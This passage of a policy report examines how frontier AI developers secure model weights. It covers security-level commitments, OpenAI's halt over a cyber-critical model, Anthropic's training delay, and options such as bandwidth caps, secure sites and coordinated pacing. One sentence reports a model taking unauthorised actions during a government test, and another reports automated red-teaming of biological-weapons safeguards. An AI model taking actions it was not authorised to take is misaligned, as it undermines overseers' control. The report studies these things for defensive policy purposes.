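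Anthropic moved faster on a different goal, which was to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the outside researchers it pays to look for them. It met this goal on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the outside researchers had needed weeks or months. The work was almost entirely software, so AI could do much of it.

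Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. Its list of what should be ready at that point includes the moonshots and the central records but not the "leveling up" goal, which is due up to six months later. Much of the hardening that protects the weights falls under that goal, so it could come after the models reach this capability. Anthropic also observes that security depends on the weakest link, but it could finish a "strong majority" of the improvements without fixing that link.

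### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

| Developer and threshold | Security required | Who decides whether it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation | SL2 with additions, called SL2+ | Internal governance bodies |
| Google DeepMind: AI has made AI progress substantially faster | SL3 | Internal governance bodies |
| Google DeepMind: AI can replace any team of its AI researchers at similar cost | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Internal governance bodies |
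| OpenAI: "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research | A list of controls, with no RAND level | The chief executive, advised by an internal group; outside auditors check the controls |
| OpenAI: "Critical" ability in the same areas | No further development until OpenAI has specified a standard | The chief executive, advised by the same group |

Neither company attaches a date to any of these levels. (Anthropic's judge is also internal: its chief executive and a designated officer approve the risk assessment, and the board and an oversight trust must agree as well if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.)

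Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is the most clearly tied to RAND's scale of security levels. The company chose SL2+ for models that could help with weapons because the people who would gain most from such help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the weights. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at hacking, but thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much, given that defenders could also use AI. It recommends stronger security for models that accelerate AI research, because a thief could use one to build more capable AI.

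Google DeepMind can also depart from these levels and judge its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This rule is sensible when a company's rivals are well protected. But if every developer used it, all of them could stay well below the recommended level and cite each other's security as justification.

The company adds that it may decide on the specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time. This works for software, which engineers can change quickly, but a site or chip that has to be ready by then must be specified years earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, welcomes SL2+ for its attention to insiders but criticises the framework for not explaining who can block a release or when outside experts would be involved.

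OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes something like a lead time. By the time its models reach High capability in AI research, roughly equal to giving each researcher a capable engineering assistant, OpenAI must have made significant progress on the security it will need at Critical. OpenAI does not specify how much progress is required, or on what. The controls for High include limited access, strong authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits, but OpenAI does not name the class of attacker they should stop.

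OpenAI's internal advisory group can't delay a decision, because the company's leaders may act without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it meets Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own practice (OpenAI, 2026).

### The first model to reach Critical

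In August 2026, OpenAI had to act on its promise to halt. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still under development. The next day it announced stricter controls, including stronger encryption and protection of the weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

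Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Many Astra workloads had yet to be moved to better-protected systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold, the company's first to do so.

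This is fairly good evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. OpenAI accepted what it called great cost and delays, and some of the work stopped within a day. But the framework called for all further development to stop until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and work that met the new controls continued. OpenAI itself judges whether those controls amount to a Critical standard.

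OpenAI also wrote its stronger requirements late. It had promised such a standard in April 2025, but by its own account it defined the new rules for research systems in the weeks after a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In that time it could introduce isolated test environments, tighter network rules, encryption and monitoring, which are all useful but don't require a new building, a new chip or a vetted workforce. A company that waits until it reaches the threshold has time to add only the measures that are quick to introduce. Three months after OpenAI confirmed the result, the reported security review still put the company at or just below SL3.

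### The dispute over loosened commitments

Critics accuse Anthropic of relaxing its promises whenever they were about to become burdensome, and the dates partly support them. Days before ASL-3 took effect, the company excluded more insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. On 10 February 2026 it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher. Its policy required a written case at that threshold that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. In May it postponed the moonshots ten days before they were due.

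Anthropic moved people from the moonshots to the "leveling up" work because it expected a greater safety benefit sooner, a choice consistent with RAND's general advice to finish the lower levels first. For the research threshold, its stated reason was that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the rewrite at length. Williams and Freund report that the company also worried that if crossing a threshold meant a costly upgrade or a pause, its own staff would have a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it.

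That is a flaw in the if-then design, but removing the consequence is an odd remedy. Developers could keep the commitment and have an outside evaluator with no stake in the answer decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has moved a little in this direction. Since April, its oversight trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the company must commission one if its models cross the research threshold and it has heavily redacted the public report. The yearly outside audit covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

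thezvi reads the new policy as a plan, with almost nothing in it that would bind the company. Anthropic promises a strong argument that its models are safe and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. The omission that worries him most is that no step in the policy must go well before a release. He also thinks a company should commit to keeping the practical ability to pause, since it may otherwise find that it can't. This last point applies directly to lead times. A developer that has never planned for a pause will have customers, contracts and training runs that all assume it won't happen.

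Williams and Freund began with a similar reaction and became more favourable. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and no existing protection became weaker. Their main worry is that other companies will copy the weaker promises without also publishing roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic has at least shown that it can still slow down when it isn't obliged to. In November its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) a delay in training its next model.

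Some critics now also doubt the remaining promises, because the pause had seemed more binding than it was. Williams and Freund understand the doubt, and think regaining trust will depend on Anthropic following through on the new policy. The roadmap's two security deadlines in 2027 will be an early test.

Anthropic's strongest defence is that one company can't make the world safe by itself. If it pauses to build better protections and others don't, the least careful developers set the pace of development. Google DeepMind makes the same argument about security, where it is partly convincing because a spy who can't get one company's weights may steal a rival's similar model. The argument is less convincing for the company with the best model, because a thief couldn't find an equal one elsewhere.

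Anthropic's defenders also sometimes conflate SL4 with SL5. Anthropic turned SL4 from its own obligation into advice for the industry. Karnofsky says that SL5 isn't currently possible, and most of the specialists polled in Berkeley thought no company would reach SL5 without government help. SL4 would be expensive and depends heavily on chip makers, but nobody has shown that a rich developer couldn't reach it alone. The case for dropping the SL4 obligation rests on cost and competition, which a company can weigh differently as its revenue grows.

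Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could instead promise a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the goals on its roadmap. Such a promise would suit items with long lead times because the company could keep it whatever its rivals did, outsiders could check it each year, and nobody would first have to agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

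## What can be done when capability arrives before protection

A developer whose model becomes dangerous before its defences are ready can't make up the missing years of security work, but it can make theft less likely or less harmful. Most of its options work quickly because they involve giving something up, such as a training run or a copy of the weights, and require no new buildings or chips. The developer can combine most of these options.

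| Option | What it protects | How soon it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | Weights that don't exist yet | At once | A smaller lead over rivals |
| Train the model but don't release it | The public, against misuse of the product | At once | Lost revenue |
| Cut copies, sites and people with access | The weights | Days to weeks | Slower research, less computing capacity |
| Cap outgoing data | Large files, such as weights | Days to weeks | Less use of the model |
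| Move the model to a small secure site | A finished model | Weeks if the site exists, years if it doesn't | Few users and no large training runs |
| Ask the state for help or custody | Whatever the state agrees to guard | Days for a warning, years for a building | Loss of control |
| Agree a pace with rivals | The developer's position while it waits | Probably months | Legal risk, and reliance on rivals' honesty |
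| Go ahead and disclose the risk | Nothing directly, but outsiders can prepare | At once | Embarrassment, and some help to attackers |

### Delaying training

Delaying training gives a future model's weights complete protection from theft while the delay lasts, because the weights don't exist yet. This works only if the developer decides to delay before training starts, since the checkpoints saved during the run are already worth stealing.

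Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text) by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and that no incident prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had earlier stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

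Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work. The reassignment may help more than the delay itself, because engineers who know the training code are well placed to find the programs that read the weights, though they can't do much to speed up the construction of a building. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

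One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone how much the pause slowed Anthropic's work.

The delay probably has little effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, while the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic would make up more than 90 percent. Amodei and the group may be measuring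 different things, since a particular model can arrive weeks late while the research that makes its successors dangerous stays almost on schedule.

Even the full six weeks is short compared with the lead times of the protections that leading developers lack.

| Protection | Lead time | Share that six weeks covers |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a stolen key and fixing the related flaw (Microsoft, 2023) | 17 days | All |
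| Finding and centralising all copies of the weights (worked example) | 3 months | 46 percent |
| Activating SL5 after full preparation (SL5 Task Force's target) | 6 months | 23 percent |
| Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 243 days | 17 percent |
| Sign-in that resists phishing, for 92 percent of staff (Microsoft) | 17 months | 8 percent |
| Isolated site, from design to accreditation (worked example) | 33 months | 4 percent |
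| New chip security features, from specification to supply (worked example) | 42 months | 3 percent |

Anthropic would need about 24 consecutive six-week delays to cover the lead time for the isolated site. A single six-week delay is useful for finishing quick security upgrades already under way or the last stage of a longer project.

### Training a model but holding it back

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Amodei said that the existing classifiers fell short of what more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Models already on sale stayed available.

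Holding a model back keeps it from criminals who would misuse it. It also prevents distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one, because outsiders can't query the model to collect its answers. Distillers often use networks of fraudulent accounts, and early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new countermeasures cut the data they collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

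A developer that withholds a model because it is good at hacking or weapons research still needs all the security it was missing, since the weights remain as easy to steal as before. They sit on the same servers, within reach of the same employees, and a state that wants the model can now get it only by theft.

The commercial cost of delaying a release can be large. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought the decision had real commercial consequences.

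A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research still gets much of the model's value, so withholding release does little to slow the next model. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Both waits do far more than the six-week delay because they recur with each model. But two months is only a quarter of the time a contractor's employee waits for a Top Secret clearance.

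### Cutting copies, sites and people

Storing the weights in fewer data centres gives attackers fewer places to try. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of a successful theft in a year, a developer with ten sites has about a 40 percent chance of losing its weights that year, and one with two sites has about a 10 percent chance. Reducing the number of sites would help less where they all run the same software, because one flaw could let attackers into any of them.

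A developer can delete spare copies of model weights and withdraw permissions within days, once it knows where the copies are and who can read them. But it loses the computing capacity of any site it gives up. Anthropic has been adding capacity at outside providers, so cutting sites would reverse part of that growth. Researchers who lose access have to ask others to run their experiments, and the few people who keep access become the obvious targets for recruitment or blackmail.

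Outside software is another route to the weights. Anthropic is replacing third-party components with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The Cathedral intrusion makes this easy to understand, although it went through business tools and did not reach the weights. Writing and testing the new code takes time, and Anthropic's engineers will make their own mistakes in it, so a developer in a hurry would do better to disconnect tools it can manage without.

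Cutting access can also conflict with outside oversight. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators need to use a model and see how the company works, but they rarely need a copy of the model's weights, so Anthropic can keep working with them while reducing the number of people who can read the weights.

### Capping outgoing data

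A cap on outgoing data slows theft, because the time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection's rate. A two-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 megabits per second takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 185 days.

| What the thief copies | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 185 days |
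| The same weights, compressed to a quarter of their size | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 100 megabytes of code | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 10 kilobytes of research notes | 0.008 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

A thief may accept a slightly worse model, so a developer should base the bandwidth cap on the smallest compressed version of the weights that would still be useful. The cap should apply to total traffic across all connections, because a thief with ten separate routes, each capped at 1 megabit per second, needs only 18.5 days to copy the full file.

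Slowing the copy helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it finishes. Suppose the security team has a 2 percent chance each day of detecting it. A thief who needs 18.5 days has a 69 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs 185 days has a 2 percent chance. Against a state that hides its traffic well, the daily chance of detection might be only 0.5 percent, which would give the thief about a 40 percent chance of finishing the 185-day copy unnoticed. A developer that introduces a cap therefore also has to improve its monitoring and rehearse cutting the connection when an alarm goes off.

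The cap does almost nothing to protect short secrets. An attacker could still copy out the research notes in the table before anyone could read an alert, and even the code within 15 minutes. The cap also does not stop a technician from carrying a disk out of the building.

How disruptive a bandwidth cap is depends on how the developer uses the model. A cap of 10 megabits per second can carry the output of about 6,000 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. That would support a good deal of internal research but hardly a public product with millions of users. At 1 megabit per second, the number falls to about 600. A developer can set the limit in its existing network equipment fairly quickly, although the separate hardware that the SL5 Standard calls for is safer.

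### A small secure site for a finished model

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Four servers with eight H100 chips each could hold one copy of a two-terabyte model, with some memory left over for running it. A set of servers this small needs much less power, cooling and shielding than a training site.

The Institute for Progress has proposed pilot sites, which the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would fund or build, that would double as "emergency" secure facilities of this kind. Four servers can answer only a limited number of requests, so officials and the developer would have to decide who most needed the model.

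Speed depends on whether the site already exists. If it does, staff could carry the encrypted weights there on disks and probably have the model running within weeks. If it doesn't, building it could take several years, as even an ordinary SCIF can. The Institute for Progress warns that if US national security suddenly depended on protecting leading AI systems from other states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it.

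Moving the model also protects it only from that day on. The developer has to destroy every other copy, including backups and checkpoints, and can't know whether someone stole one before the move. If the model's main use is to help train its successor, that work must either stop or continue at the less secure site, where the successor's weights will be just as exposed.

### Help or custody from the state

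Some government help could arrive within days. An intelligence agency that learns of a plan to steal a model can warn the developer, if the law allows it and someone at the company has the clearance to hear the details. The Institute for Progress wants the government to send regular and emergency reports on such threats, and to speed up clearances for key staff. It also suggests considering reserves of critical AI components, like the national petroleum reserve, so that secure capacity could grow quickly in an emergency.

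Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers should have strong standards for protecting weights and should work with the government against major attackers. He also wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic already had a working relationship with the intelligence agencies by then. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations.

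The state can intervene abruptly. According to the same article, late on a Friday in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Such an order can keep foreign users from misusing or distilling a model, but it does not change how the weights are secured. If a similar order covered employees, it could remove many of the people who maintain the developer's defences, since a large share of technical staff at AI companies are probably not US citizens.

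Full government custody would give the weights armed guards and counterintelligence staff, which no company can assemble quickly. But the government would first need a data centre secure enough to hold them. Its security record is also mixed, as the theft of its vetting files in 2015 and the missing hard drives at Los Alamos showed. A developer that hands over its model may also struggle to get it back or influence how officials use it.

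### Agreeing a pace with rivals

If all the leading developers slow down together, none of them loses its place by waiting for its security to catch up. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter saying that society may need the option to buy time, partly to "develop security measures" (quoted in Reece, 2026). *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) includes the objection that such aims are a little vague and that a slowdown needs concrete uses. Security uses are easy to name, because a developer can list the protections it lacks and how many months each one needs.

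By September, Amodei (2026) was also arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each increase in capability. According to Deutscher, they also wrote that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay for OpenAI's next flagship model.

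The proposal extends the if-then design of the companies' own policies to the whole industry. It has the same weakness for security work that takes a long time, unless the companies agree well in advance which security each step requires. It also needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is useful for tracking pretraining, but later training by trial and reward could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its perplexity.

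Amodei and Lifland disagree about what a common pace should limit. Amodei is open to capping the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards haven't kept up, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers the cap. Amodei's approach has an advantage for weight security, because inspectors can check a building's accreditation much more easily than a model's alignment. Amodei also wants auditors to simulate attacks to test how well companies protect their weights. The advantage of a cap on computing power is that nobody would have to judge, under commercial pressure, whether a half-finished defence is good enough.

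Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A developer can still delay its own training without consulting anyone, as Anthropic did.

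The government could avoid most of this difficulty by setting the pace itself. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require US companies to slow down, and that the rules would take little time to set up. Amodei suggested that Congress give a federal AI centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted.

An American rule would not bind Chinese developers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on an Anthropic report concludes that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced companies in both countries to act under the same conditions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research. Much of their plan concerns verification because neither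 side would trust the other. Such a treaty could give developers the years they need to reach SL5, but negotiating it would also take time, and developers can't base their security plans on a treaty that may never be agreed.

### Going ahead and disclosing the risk

A developer can also continue and tell others what it can't defend against. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it stated that its security did not cover states using novel chains of zero-days. Disclosure takes few resources and has an immediate effect. Governments can decide whether to offer help, and other people can prepare for the model leaking, for instance by fixing the flaws that a stolen model would find.

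Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment that covers security each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally. He also wants outside evaluators placed inside the companies, because he thinks the public otherwise has little reason to trust the companies' own accounts. An evaluator could read the details that a published report must leave out to keep them from attackers.

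Disclosure leaves the weights as exposed as before, and most of the people who would suffer from a theft have no say in the decision. Disclosure would be more useful if the company also named the missing protections and said when it expects to have them. Readers could then see how long the gap is likely to last and whether the company is closing it.

### Whether to stop alone

Anthropic said in an earlier statement, quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation needed. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week pause could use up much of a company's lead. If the new leader has worse security, a spy may soon steal a similar model, and the company that paused will have less influence over what happens next.

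But a lead that can be stolen is worth less than it appears. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, which is generous, since Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the rival has a 40 percent chance of stealing the weights and catching up at once, the expected lead is only 5.4 months. A pause that shortens the lead by a month and a half leaves the expected lead unchanged if it reduces the chance of theft to 28 percent. If the pause shortens the lead by only three days, as the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests, reducing the chance to 39 percent is enough, though a pause with so little effect on progress would also do little to slow AI development.

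A longer pause soon uses up the lead. A developer that waited 33 months for an isolated site would be two years behind the same rival when the site opened. Lifland makes a similar argument about alignment, which he thinks needs many years of slower progress, far more than the US lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to it. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

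A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used an example to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when a careful company builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, the careful company shouldn't step aside. The example assumes that the company keeps control of what it builds. If a theft reduced the chance of a good outcome to 40 percent, carrying on would have no advantage once the chance of theft reached 50 percent.

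The company may also lose less by giving up first place than this reasoning implies. Amodei believes that careful companies influence the rest of the industry by example, and he accepts that this works to some extent even for companies that aren't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to race, since trying to lead also pushes rivals to go faster. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

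A short pause seems justified when a developer can name the protections it will finish in that time. How long it can pause without losing its lead also depends on its security, because a rival that cannot steal the weights or distil the model takes longer to catch up.
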